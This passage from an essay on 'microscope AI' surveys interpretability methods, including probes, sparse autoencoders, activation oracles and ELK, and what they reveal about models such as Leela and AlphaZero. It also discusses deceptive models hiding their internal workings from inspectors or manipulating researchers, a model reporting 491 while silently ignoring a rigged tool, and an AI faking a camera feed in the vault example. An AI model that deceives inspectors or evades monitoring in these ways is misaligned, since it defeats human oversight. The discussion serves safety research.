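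The last result seems to conflict with that of Maar and colleagues, probably because the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen looked for identifiable features that steer the line towards its ending, while Maar and colleagues measured whether lines lean towards a family of rhymes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) supports the view that larger models plan more. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, probes at the line break found clear signs of a planned rhyme only in each family's largest model.

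These experiments are evidence against the idea that a predictor merely stores facts, but they don't show that predictors choose outputs for their effects on people. A network trained on an engine's moves has to anticipate the engine's search, and a network trained on verse has to anticipate poets, who choose their rhymes in advance. The planning in these studies is consistent with a system that predicts planners, and it extends no further than the board or the end of the line. This evidence doesn't undermine Byrnes's requirement, but Hubinger's rule that developers should halt at any sign of optimization looks too strict, because it might require them to halt at a model that plans rhymes, depending on how they distinguish planning from optimization.

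### Building the query interface by hand

Byrnes's suggestion partly answers Hubinger's problem. A chatbot's training shapes both what it knows and how it responds to questions, so people can query its knowledge only through a learned habit of answering. Byrnes proposed that people build the interface themselves, separately from the training objective. Developers would then need a safe training procedure that yields a good world model, and a separate way to query it. He thought interpretability tools were about as good an interface as any. He hoped they would not only list features but also extract the causal relations between them, so that people could ask what would happen under different conditions. People might also search through chains of causes for a way to bring about a result they wanted.

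Suppose researchers trained a model on medical records and learned from it that one protein raises the level of a second protein, which damages nerve cells. An ordinary program could then search a map of such links for places where a drug might break the chain. Programmers would have written the search code, so they could read its objective and set a limit on the search. Karnofsky's argument for tool AI assumed that programmers can separate calculation from execution. That assumption would be reasonable again here, at least for this part of the system.

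A hand-built interface doesn't stop training from putting a search inside the world model, as Leela shows. A program that searches for ways to achieve results will also produce some plans too complicated for people to check, which was Yudkowsky's objection to tools. Byrnes considered it an open question whether a safe training procedure exists. He described his half-joking plan to run the training under encryption in an underground bunker, cut the power, and dig up the computer to inspect the model. Even then, he thought, an ambitious misaligned system might leave manipulative traps on the hard drive.

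### Finding an optimizer in time

The check for internal optimizers has to show that there are none, which is much harder than finding one. Jenner and colleagues knew from the rules of chess which squares to examine, and Lindsey and colleagues knew where the rhyme would fall. An inspector trying to rule out optimization has no such guide and must examine nearly everything the network computes. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

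Hubinger warned that a model might begin to optimize, and possibly become deceptive, before inspection tools could detect it. A deceptive model might then disguise its internal workings, making later inspections less likely to succeed. For a related proposal, he therefore argued that inspections must be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears. Even an inspector more capable than the model could fail if hiding deception is easier than finding it.

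Developers could train the model to pass the inspection, an option Hubinger considered for other proposals. This might steer training away from deception before any appears, but, as with feedback on process, the model might learn only to look safe. Microscope developers who instead stop and start again whenever a model fails face a weaker version of the same risk. By keeping the first model that passes, they select for models that pass, and some of those may pass because the tools missed something.

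Research on chess suggests that finding an algorithm inside a model may not be enough to predict what the model will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that the chess network Leela solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. They found 8,648 of these, using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues. The look-ahead was working normally, but the late layers favoured safer moves and overrode it. When they changed activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

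Someone who tested only Leela's moves would conclude that it couldn't find these combinations. Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether a network contains look-ahead, which supports the case for inspecting its internals. But an inspector who found the look-ahead and stopped there would have predicted the wrong moves, because predicting them also requires knowing what the rest of the network does with the result.

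Evidence from language models is somewhat encouraging. Hanna and Ameisen found planning features in Qwen-3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, even though these models often failed to choose "an" where it was needed. The mechanism was present before the behaviour was reliable. If dangerous optimization develops in the same gradual way, inspectors would have time to notice it. But it might not develop that way, and an unfamiliar objective would be much harder to recognize than a feature for "accountant".

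Hubinger also discussed checking that a model is myopic, which might be easier than looking for deception directly. A myopic model determines its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to a correct answer, and not by the output's consequences. He proposed this check for other kinds of AI, but in the 2019 discussion he said that the feature Byrnes valued in microscopes was exactly what he wanted from myopia. The check also suits the evidence better than a ban on all optimization, since a network that looks ahead only to predict a chess engine could pass. Inspectors would still have to find out what each search was for, which may be as hard as finding the search.

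### What people see and what they do with it

With a microscope, the model affects the world only through the people who study it, and this protects them only if what they read is not deceptive. One commenter in the 2019 discussion argued that a computer could be dangerous even with no connection to anything, because it might manipulate researchers who looked at the learned weights. The commenter added that it might be worse than an agent with visible controls, since an agent's faults could show up at a much smaller scale of training.

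To manipulate its inspectors deliberately, a model would need an internal optimizer, information about how inspectors work, and some way to shape the features they read. An ordinary predictor might well have the information, since its training text could include interpretability papers, but no part of it would aim to influence the inspectors. Deliberate manipulation is therefore mainly a risk when inspectors miss an optimizer, and in that case having humans read the features adds little protection. It may even make matters worse if people trust a finding more because they found it themselves.

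Gurkenglas proposed limiting the danger by training the model only on an abstract game, such as Nomic, in which changing the rules is part of play. The model would learn to reason without learning about people, so it couldn't tailor an attack to them. Byrnes answered that such a model might be safer but would be far less useful, since it couldn't work out what causes Alzheimer's disease. He suspected that it could also learn quite a bit about the world from observing its own algorithm. Developers who want to learn about people from a microscope have to train it on data about people and accept the added risk.

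Accurate knowledge can also do harm. Keeping decisions with people is reassuring only as far as we trust those people, and someone who wanted to spread a virus could use a model to learn how it spreads. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but that training offers little protection against someone who has the weights and the tools to read them. Developers would have to control access to the model, and they couldn't take back a discovery once someone had understood it.

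Knowledge about AI is a special case because people could use it to build the agents that microscopes are meant to replace. Hubinger suggested that people might use microscopes to learn how to safely build other systems for the jobs microscopes can't do. The same knowledge could also help careless developers build such systems. Gurkenglas recommended learning about AI design by studying the optimizers that form inside a model trained on an abstract game.

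Byrnes distinguished between knowing what a particular trained model has learned, which he thought was great for safety, and knowing why one network design works better than another, which he thought mostly helps to make AI more powerful. Olah replied that many people expect the first to lead to the second. For example, InceptionV1 has a cluster of neurons that detect curved surfaces in three dimensions, and finding it suggests where to add neurons so that a model handles such surfaces better. In practice, he said, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. But when he asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, nearly all of them wanted steps for improving their models.

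According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah accepted that interpretability would probably speed up AI development, but was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh this. Hubinger worried that STEM AI's inventions could make dangerous AI easier to build. The same worry applies to microscopes, although researchers could also use a microscope trained on human data to study alignment. Whether they would do so before others used it to build agents depends on who has the microscope and how far ahead they are.

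## How knowledge is read out of a model

The safety argument assumes that people can turn a network's numbers into knowledge. Researchers do this in two ways, according to Sharkey and colleagues. They either start with a concept and look for where the network represents it, or break the network into parts and try to work out what each part does. Microscope AI depends more on the second approach, because its purpose is to show people things they hadn't thought to look for.

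### Probes

A probe is the simplest of these instruments. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model registers the native language of the person who wrote an English essay. They collect essays by Japanese and German writers, run them through the model, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a small classifier to the recordings:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w·a is the sum of each activation times its weight. The constant b shifts the threshold, and p is the estimated probability that the writer is Japanese. Fitting changes only w and b, not the language model. If the probe does well on essays by writers who weren't used in the fitting, the activations contain information about native language.

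Probes take little computation to train, and researchers can measure how often they err. But someone has to supply the concept and the labelled examples, so a probe can't reveal a cause of disease that nobody has thought of. A probe may also track the wrong thing. If the Japanese writers in the collection wrote mostly about trains, w may pick out writing about trains instead of the writer's native language. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes need carefully chosen data and detect only correlations. Even a perfect probe for native language wouldn't show that the model uses that information.

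### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. From the activations x of one layer, its encoder calculates a strength f for each direction d in its learned list of features, and most of the strengths come out as zero. Its decoder adds up the results to approximate the original:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

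The first term is the squared distance between the original and the approximation. The second is λ times the total strength, and it pushes the autoencoder towards short descriptions.

A layer with two neurons is enough to show the effect. Suppose its activations are x = (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and the list contains three directions: (1, 0), which responds to wheels; (0, 1), which responds to windows; and (0.6, 0.8), which responds to whole cars.

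| Description of x | Approximation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wheel + 4 window | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 car | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.95 car | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Both exact descriptions are correct, but "car" has a lower loss. A slightly weaker "car" has an even lower loss, so the method tends to understate how strong its features are. Real sparse autoencoders do the same with thousands of neurons and sometimes millions of directions.

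This method can find features that nobody specified in advance, which microscope AI requires. However, the loss measures only how accurate and how short the autoencoder's description is, so the features may not be ones the network uses. The autoencoder in the example would produce a car feature even if the network handled wheels and windows separately in every later layer.

The features also come without labels. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training would reward unreadable directions just as much as readable ones. A person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and propose a label. Researchers then test the label by using it to predict when the feature will be active on other text. A label that describes only something correlated with the feature can pass this test and then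 fail when the data change. If a feature matches no human concept, it will most likely be labeled with the nearest one.

### Attribution and interventions

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and let the rest of the network run. The experiments on Leela's chess squares and Claude's rhymes worked this way. A large model has too many features to test each one, so researchers first use attribution, which estimates the effects from slopes:

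effect on the output ≈ slope × change in the feature

If raising a feature by one unit raises an answer's score by 0.4, and the feature is currently at 5, removing the feature by setting it to zero should lower the score by about 2. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, because the slope changes as the feature does. Researchers therefore use attribution to find features that may affect the answer, then intervene on those features to test whether they do.

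Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which, suggested that a "Texas" feature led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best standard available because it doesn't depend on the explanation. If the feature had stood for something other than the state, the swap would probably have failed.

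The features came from a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates the original but could produce the same outputs through a different mechanism. Running the intervention in the original model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Interventions also show effects only on the inputs that researchers try, and a large change can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Removing an important feature may have little effect if another part of the network compensates.

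### Formulas and programs

A formula is more useful to a scientist than a description of a network's features and the links between them, because the scientist can use it without the network. Symbolic regression searches for a formula by trying combinations of variables and operations and keeping those that fit the data well for their length. The number of possible formulas grows so fast with the number of variables that the search usually fails on complicated data.

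Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used a network to break the search for a formula into smaller searches. They simulated particles that exert forces on one another and trained a network to predict how the particles would accelerate. One part of the network computed a short list of numbers for each pair of particles. Another part added up these numbers for each particle and calculated its acceleration. A penalty during training kept most of the numbers close to zero. The rest were simple combinations of the true forces, so the researchers could recover the force laws by running symbolic regression on the first part alone. In a test on simulated dark matter, the extracted formula predicted unfamiliar cases better than the network did.

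In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted whole programs from small neural networks that read a sequence one item at a time and update a memory. They trained the networks on tasks such as adding binary numbers. Their software then simplified each network, translated the states of its memory into whole numbers or bits, searched for a rule that gave the next state, and wrote the result as Python code. It solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs from examples of the same tasks, solved 30, but failed on 13 that the software solved.

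Both methods work only if there is a short rule to find. Michaud and colleagues chose tasks that have one, and Cranmer and colleagues built their network around pairs of particles because forces act between pairs. There is probably no short formula for telling dog breeds apart. Even where a short rule exists, researchers may look for it in the wrong form. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A search limited to sums and remainders would not have found this method.

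### Reporters that answer questions

In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model, the reporter, to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Training requires correct answers, so they used cases where the answer was known from the text. For example, they told a chatbot to talk like a pirate, recorded its activations during a conversation, and trained the reporter to answer questions about the chatbot's tone.

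Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. These were questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations. The researchers tested their reporters, which they called activation oracles, on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In one test, the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Across four such tests, the best oracles did at least as well as every earlier method of that kind.

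An oracle might get its answers by reconstructing the input text from the activations and then reading that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracles had to name that person's favourite food, sport and so on. They answered correctly about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with about 5% for an untrained reporter. The oracles were therefore extracting information that wasn't in the prompt, but they missed most of it. The open models answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly.

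Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often produce wrong guesses with no sign of uncertainty. The question can also suggest the answer. When asked whether a model represented a user as a Russian speaker, an oracle can produce a plausible reply without using much information from the activations.

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tests how much all this training adds. The researchers stored 26 million activations with the text around each one. They then gave a language model tools to look up the stored activations most similar to a new one, form a hypothesis about what they had in common, subtract that theme and search again. When asked to name the main topics of a passage from its average activations, this system covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle. It did badly at first on summaries of congressional bills because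 the collection contained few legal documents, but recovered once the researchers added some.

They concluded that trained methods do not yet extract insights beyond their training data, which casts serious doubt on using such tools to find unknown concepts. However, a person can name the topics of a passage by reading it, so performance on this task is weak evidence about which method would work best on a concept that people lack.

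### Reporters that nobody has to ask

Natural language autoencoders do without questions and right answers. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, two copies of a language model work as a pair. The verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a few short pieces of text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so English takes the place of the sparse autoencoder's list of directions. The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

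FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders they built for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers tested a verbalizer and reconstructor on the rabbit couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had studied, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in that text, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. When they added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The verbalizer's text was therefore related to what the model was about to write.

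However, the verbalizer also invents things. Given a passage about Korean history, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are right more often than specific ones, and that claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more reliable. Deleting a true claim also tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too unreliable to use for checking individual claims.

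Šekrst and Geld think the problem lies in the training objective. A successful reconstruction shows that the text identifies the activation, but a text can do that without describing it correctly, just as a shelf number identifies a book without describing its plot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their objective does not require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. However, they found that paraphrasing the text, shuffling its parts or translating it into French did little harm to the reconstruction. This is good evidence against a secret code, but the ordinary meaning of the text can guide the reconstructor even when some of its claims are false.

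Experiments by Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give some support to both sides. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model did better when it saw a verbalizer's account of its own activations than when it saw the text, so the verbalizer brought out information that the model had but couldn't state. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so other readers could get the information without the verbalizer.

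All the measures improved early in training. Accuracy on historical periods then declined while the reconstructions kept improving, as we would expect if identifying an activation and describing it usefully are different skills.

People could instead ask the model to teach them directly. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose long conversations in which a model works out what its user does and doesn't understand and adapts its explanations. They hope this could teach people concepts that no human has yet formed. They concede that the method may miss important behaviour and is poorly suited to deceptive models. A more serious drawback for microscope AI is that a good teacher has to predict how its words will affect the pupil. Byrnes valued microscopes because they don't have to do this.

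### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a diamond in a vault to illustrate a problem for any reporter that learns from human answers. An AI system guards the diamond by operating the building's machinery. A predictive model forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture. The forecast would look fine, but the predictive model could hardly have made it without representing the tampering internally.

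The obvious remedy is a reporter that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce. A direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictive model and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

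| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | No | Yes |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, where people know the truth. Both reporters answer these perfectly, so they have the same training loss. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does, because it copies the mistakes.

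Attempts to favour the translator have run into counterexamples. A translator distinguishes between cases that look identical to a person, so its answers should vary more than a simulator's, and training could reward that variation. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would defeat this approach. It uses the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible, so its answers vary but carry no information about the diamond.

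In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no feedback based only on a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if every piece of feedback is correct. They model training as feedback that can depend only on what developers observe. For example, developers who have no measurements of sunshine can't base their feedback to an AI weather reporter on whether the sun really shone. A system that gives the answers its evaluators would accept may therefore get the same feedback as an honest one. Friedl and colleagues say that their result also covers non-agentic systems such as Bengio's Scientist AI.

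The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that dishonest reporters are likely. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) gives some reason for optimism. It studied language models that answer untruthfully when a prompt mentions someone called Bob. Probes trained on easy questions in trustworthy prompts could, to a significant extent, pick out the truth on hard questions in Bob's prompts. Training on easy questions alone made them only slightly worse. The conditions were mild because the experimenters knew the true answers and could state them in human terms. A probe is also too simple to simulate a person's reasoning, whereas a reporter built from a whole language model has ample capacity to do so.

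Natural language autoencoders avoid part of the problem, because their main phase of training doesn't use human answers. But their verbalizers first learn to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's descriptions of what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this introduces unknown biases. It also makes the verbalizer start as something like a simulator. In the vault example, a description of a diamond on its pedestal might reconstruct most of the activation vector, while information about the tampering could be in the 20% to 40% of the variance that the description doesn't recover.

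The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later took up the narrower task of distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases where it predicts tampering. Such an alarm could protect the vault without a full translation of the model's knowledge. It would be less useful to scientists, who want to know what the model has learned as well as when something is unusual.

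### From the reading to the model

Suppose researchers examine a network that predicts a disease from blood tests and find a feature that seems to represent a certain protein. They might conclude that the protein causes the disease, which takes two inferences. They first infer from their reading of the feature that the network represents the protein and uses it. They then infer from the network that the protein plays a part in the disease. Either inference can be wrong even if the other is right.

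To infer something about the model from a reading, researchers need to test the model itself. They should write down what the feature is supposed to respond to and check it on new blood tests, including some where the protein level doesn't match what usually accompanies it. They should also change the feature and see whether the prediction changes as expected. Running the same method on a network with random weights is a useful control. For a trained reporter, the tests should include facts that the input doesn't contain, as with the invented people.

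A second method with different weaknesses can greatly strengthen a finding. In one test, experimenters asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran and later outweighed its result.

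Even when a feature passes an intervention test, its meaning can remain uncertain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, then asked for an odd number. It usually gave an even one. They edited the verbalizer's text to say that even numbers were penalized, added the resulting change to the activations, and got odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence about what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit would have the same effect if it changed a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs. This should be less of a problem when microscope AI is used for science, because a laboratory can measure a protein independently, and nobody can do that with a model's beliefs.

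A description of a model's internal state may also fail to explain what the model will do next. Bazzani and Mossing cite research in which several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than an ordinary transcript at predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. These readings therefore do not yet meet Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding a network.

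### From the model to the world

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to tiny movements that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that likewise gets right answers for a useless reason.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) described an image classifier that was good at recognizing horses in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. An attribution method that highlights influential pixels pointed to a line of text naming the source of the photograph, which appeared on many of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the text, the classifier no longer labeled the picture as a horse, and when they pasted the text onto a picture of a car, it labeled the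 car as a horse. Sharkey and colleagues mention a model that recognized fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

In these cases, researchers can correctly infer that the classifier uses the text, but they shouldn't conclude anything about horses from this. Accuracy tests won't reveal the problem if the test pictures come from the same collection, so researchers need data from other sources, where the accidental cues are missing. Interpretability helps by showing them which cue to look for.

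Even a cue that holds everywhere may not be a cause. The network that predicts disease might use the protein because the disease raises the protein's level. Researchers could then lower the predicted risk by suppressing the protein feature, but a drug that removed the protein from patients might not help them. Intervening on the model only tests what the model uses, so learning what causes the disease requires experiments on the disease itself, in a laboratory or a clinical trial.

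Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee that a network has found the underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' positions very well. To see whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and ran symbolic regression on its answers. Newton's law gives the force between bodies of mass m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as

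F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The formulas they obtained looked nothing like this, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to rely on rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits and didn't carry over to forces.

Cranmer and colleagues had recovered force laws with a similar search, but their network could only add up separate contributions from pairs of particles, a restriction that already contained part of the physics. Researchers using microscope AI on an unfamiliar subject wouldn't know which restrictions to build in. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that an AI that outperforms human tools in some science probably represents something people don't know. The orbit predictor shows that what the AI represents may be a patchwork that fits the training data, which is much less valuable than a law.

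Newton's law may have been somewhere in the transformer even though the extra training did not make use of it. Vafa and colleagues tested how the network extended its knowledge to a new task, but did not search all of its activations. To avoid mistaking a patchwork of rules for a law, researchers can extract the rule several times, using different samples and networks with different starting weights. If the formulas disagree, as they did here, at most one of them can be the law. Even when they agree, the formula still has to predict new observations outside the range of the training data.

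## What people have learned by looking inside models

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued against microscope AI in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He wrote that interpretability had been "mostly useless for discovering facts about the world", and he thought that learning anything new from a network's weights alone was too hard. He didn't expect anyone to learn category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, by reverse engineering the mathematician Terence Tao's brain.

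He supported this with an argument about where an unfamiliar fact might be:

- Someone has already written the fact down on the internet. People can then look it up, and they don't need a microscope.
- Nobody has written it down, and finding it takes experiments or active thinking. The AI then has to be an agent, so it is no longer a microscope.
- Nobody has written it down, but it is a deep pattern in the training data that a network could pick up from training alone. People still have to get it out of the network, which Segerie considered too hard. He also suspected that finding such patterns without exploring takes more ability than finding them by exploring. A system that could do it might surpass the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, and would probably be too dangerous.

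Segerie called this reasoning fuzzy and said he was quite uncertain. The weakest step is his assumption, in the second case, that the AI has to do the experiments. People can do them instead and train a network on the results. The network then needs no agency, and the fact becomes a pattern in the training data. This is still microscope AI, though it may be slow, which affects whether microscopes can compete with agents.

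Much therefore depends on the third case. The comparison with Tao's brain is inconclusive because researchers can record every activation in a network, run it again and change any part of it, which Segerie himself mentions as advantages over neuroscience. A better test is whether people have ever extracted a previously unknown pattern from a network.

The discoveries reported from looking inside networks vary greatly in value. Some are rediscoveries of things people already knew, which are useful mainly as evidence that the method works. Others are new hypotheses, which may still be wrong. A hypothesis becomes confirmed new knowledge when it passes a check that doesn't depend on the network, such as a proof or an experiment.

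### Familiar ideas in a self-taught chess program

Chess is a convenient place to look for new knowledge because people have studied it for centuries, so it is fairly clear what they already know. They can also check a claim about a chess position more easily than one about a disease. AlphaZero is especially interesting because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any human ideas in its network were not copied from people.

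McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used probes to look for such ideas in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). AlphaZero's network takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result. A separate program uses the network to search ahead, but the researchers studied only the network.

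The researchers wrote 116 chess concepts as small programs, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops. They added the components that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate a position. For each concept, they trained a separate probe at every layer of the network and at many stages of the network's training. Drawing on positions from 100,000 human games, they typically trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others.

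For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. They also improved from layer to layer until about the tenth of the 20 layers, then levelled off. As controls, the researchers trained probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights. These did badly for many concepts, so the information became easy to read only because of what AlphaZero had learned.

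As AlphaZero grew stronger, the probes predicted Stockfish's measure of threats better at first and then worse. The researchers also examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score made its most extreme errors. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's network probably accounted for the coming capture, while Stockfish's formula scored the current position.

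The probes found only concepts that people already knew. Segerie counts the study as a failure for microscope AI, because the researchers probed for concepts already in Stockfish and gained no fundamental new insight. He is right that nobody learned a new chess strategy from the network's insides. But a probe can find only what researchers look for, so the study couldn't have revealed an unknown strategy even if AlphaZero had many. The study is encouraging for the method because it shows that people can find human concepts in a network that had no contact with human play, though it gives little evidence about what else the network contains.

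The study also compared AlphaZero's openings during training with the history of human openings. Early in training, AlphaZero preferred different openings from those people first favoured, and it played a greater variety of moves. Researchers could learn this by watching it play, without interpretability tools.

### Unfamiliar ideas for grandmasters

Some of the same researchers then looked for concepts that had no human name. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. By the standard Elo formula, the stronger version should score about 61% of the available points against the weaker one. Their disagreements therefore probably involved things AlphaZero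 had learned late in training.

In each position, AlphaZero's search program considers many continuations and settles on one. The researchers recorded the network's activations along the chosen continuation and along several rejected ones. They then looked for a direction v in the activations such that, at each step,

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

z⁺ stands for the activations in the chosen continuation and z⁻ for those in a rejected one. Such a direction represents something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more of. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also favored directions with few nonzero entries, to keep each concept simple.

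In a preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested how well a version of the method recovered concepts that people had already labelled. The directions they found from some positions put other positions in the right order 92% of the time for a standard set of strategic themes and 76% of the time for concepts from Stockfish.

It also produces many directions, most of them useless. The researchers filtered them in two steps. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For the concepts they kept, the student improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step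 eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

Second, they tested whether each concept was new to people. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human positions. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than an equal number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

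The novelty filter may pass concepts that are not new to humans. It compares the positions that arise in two sets of games, and AlphaZero may reach unusual positions using ideas that any grandmaster would recognize. Schut and colleagues concede that judging novelty is partly subjective, since almost any complex concept is related to familiar ones.

One of their examples shows how subtle the difference can be. White wants to develop a bishop, and its natural square is e3. AlphaZero puts it on g5 first. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop goes back to e3. The pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness like this, but the researchers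 were surprised to see it used to prepare a queen sacrifice that pays off only in the long run.

To test whether people could learn such concepts, the researchers recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The grandmasters first tried to solve the puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

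| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to 11 extra puzzles, the usual calculation across concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be larger than chance alone would usually produce, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

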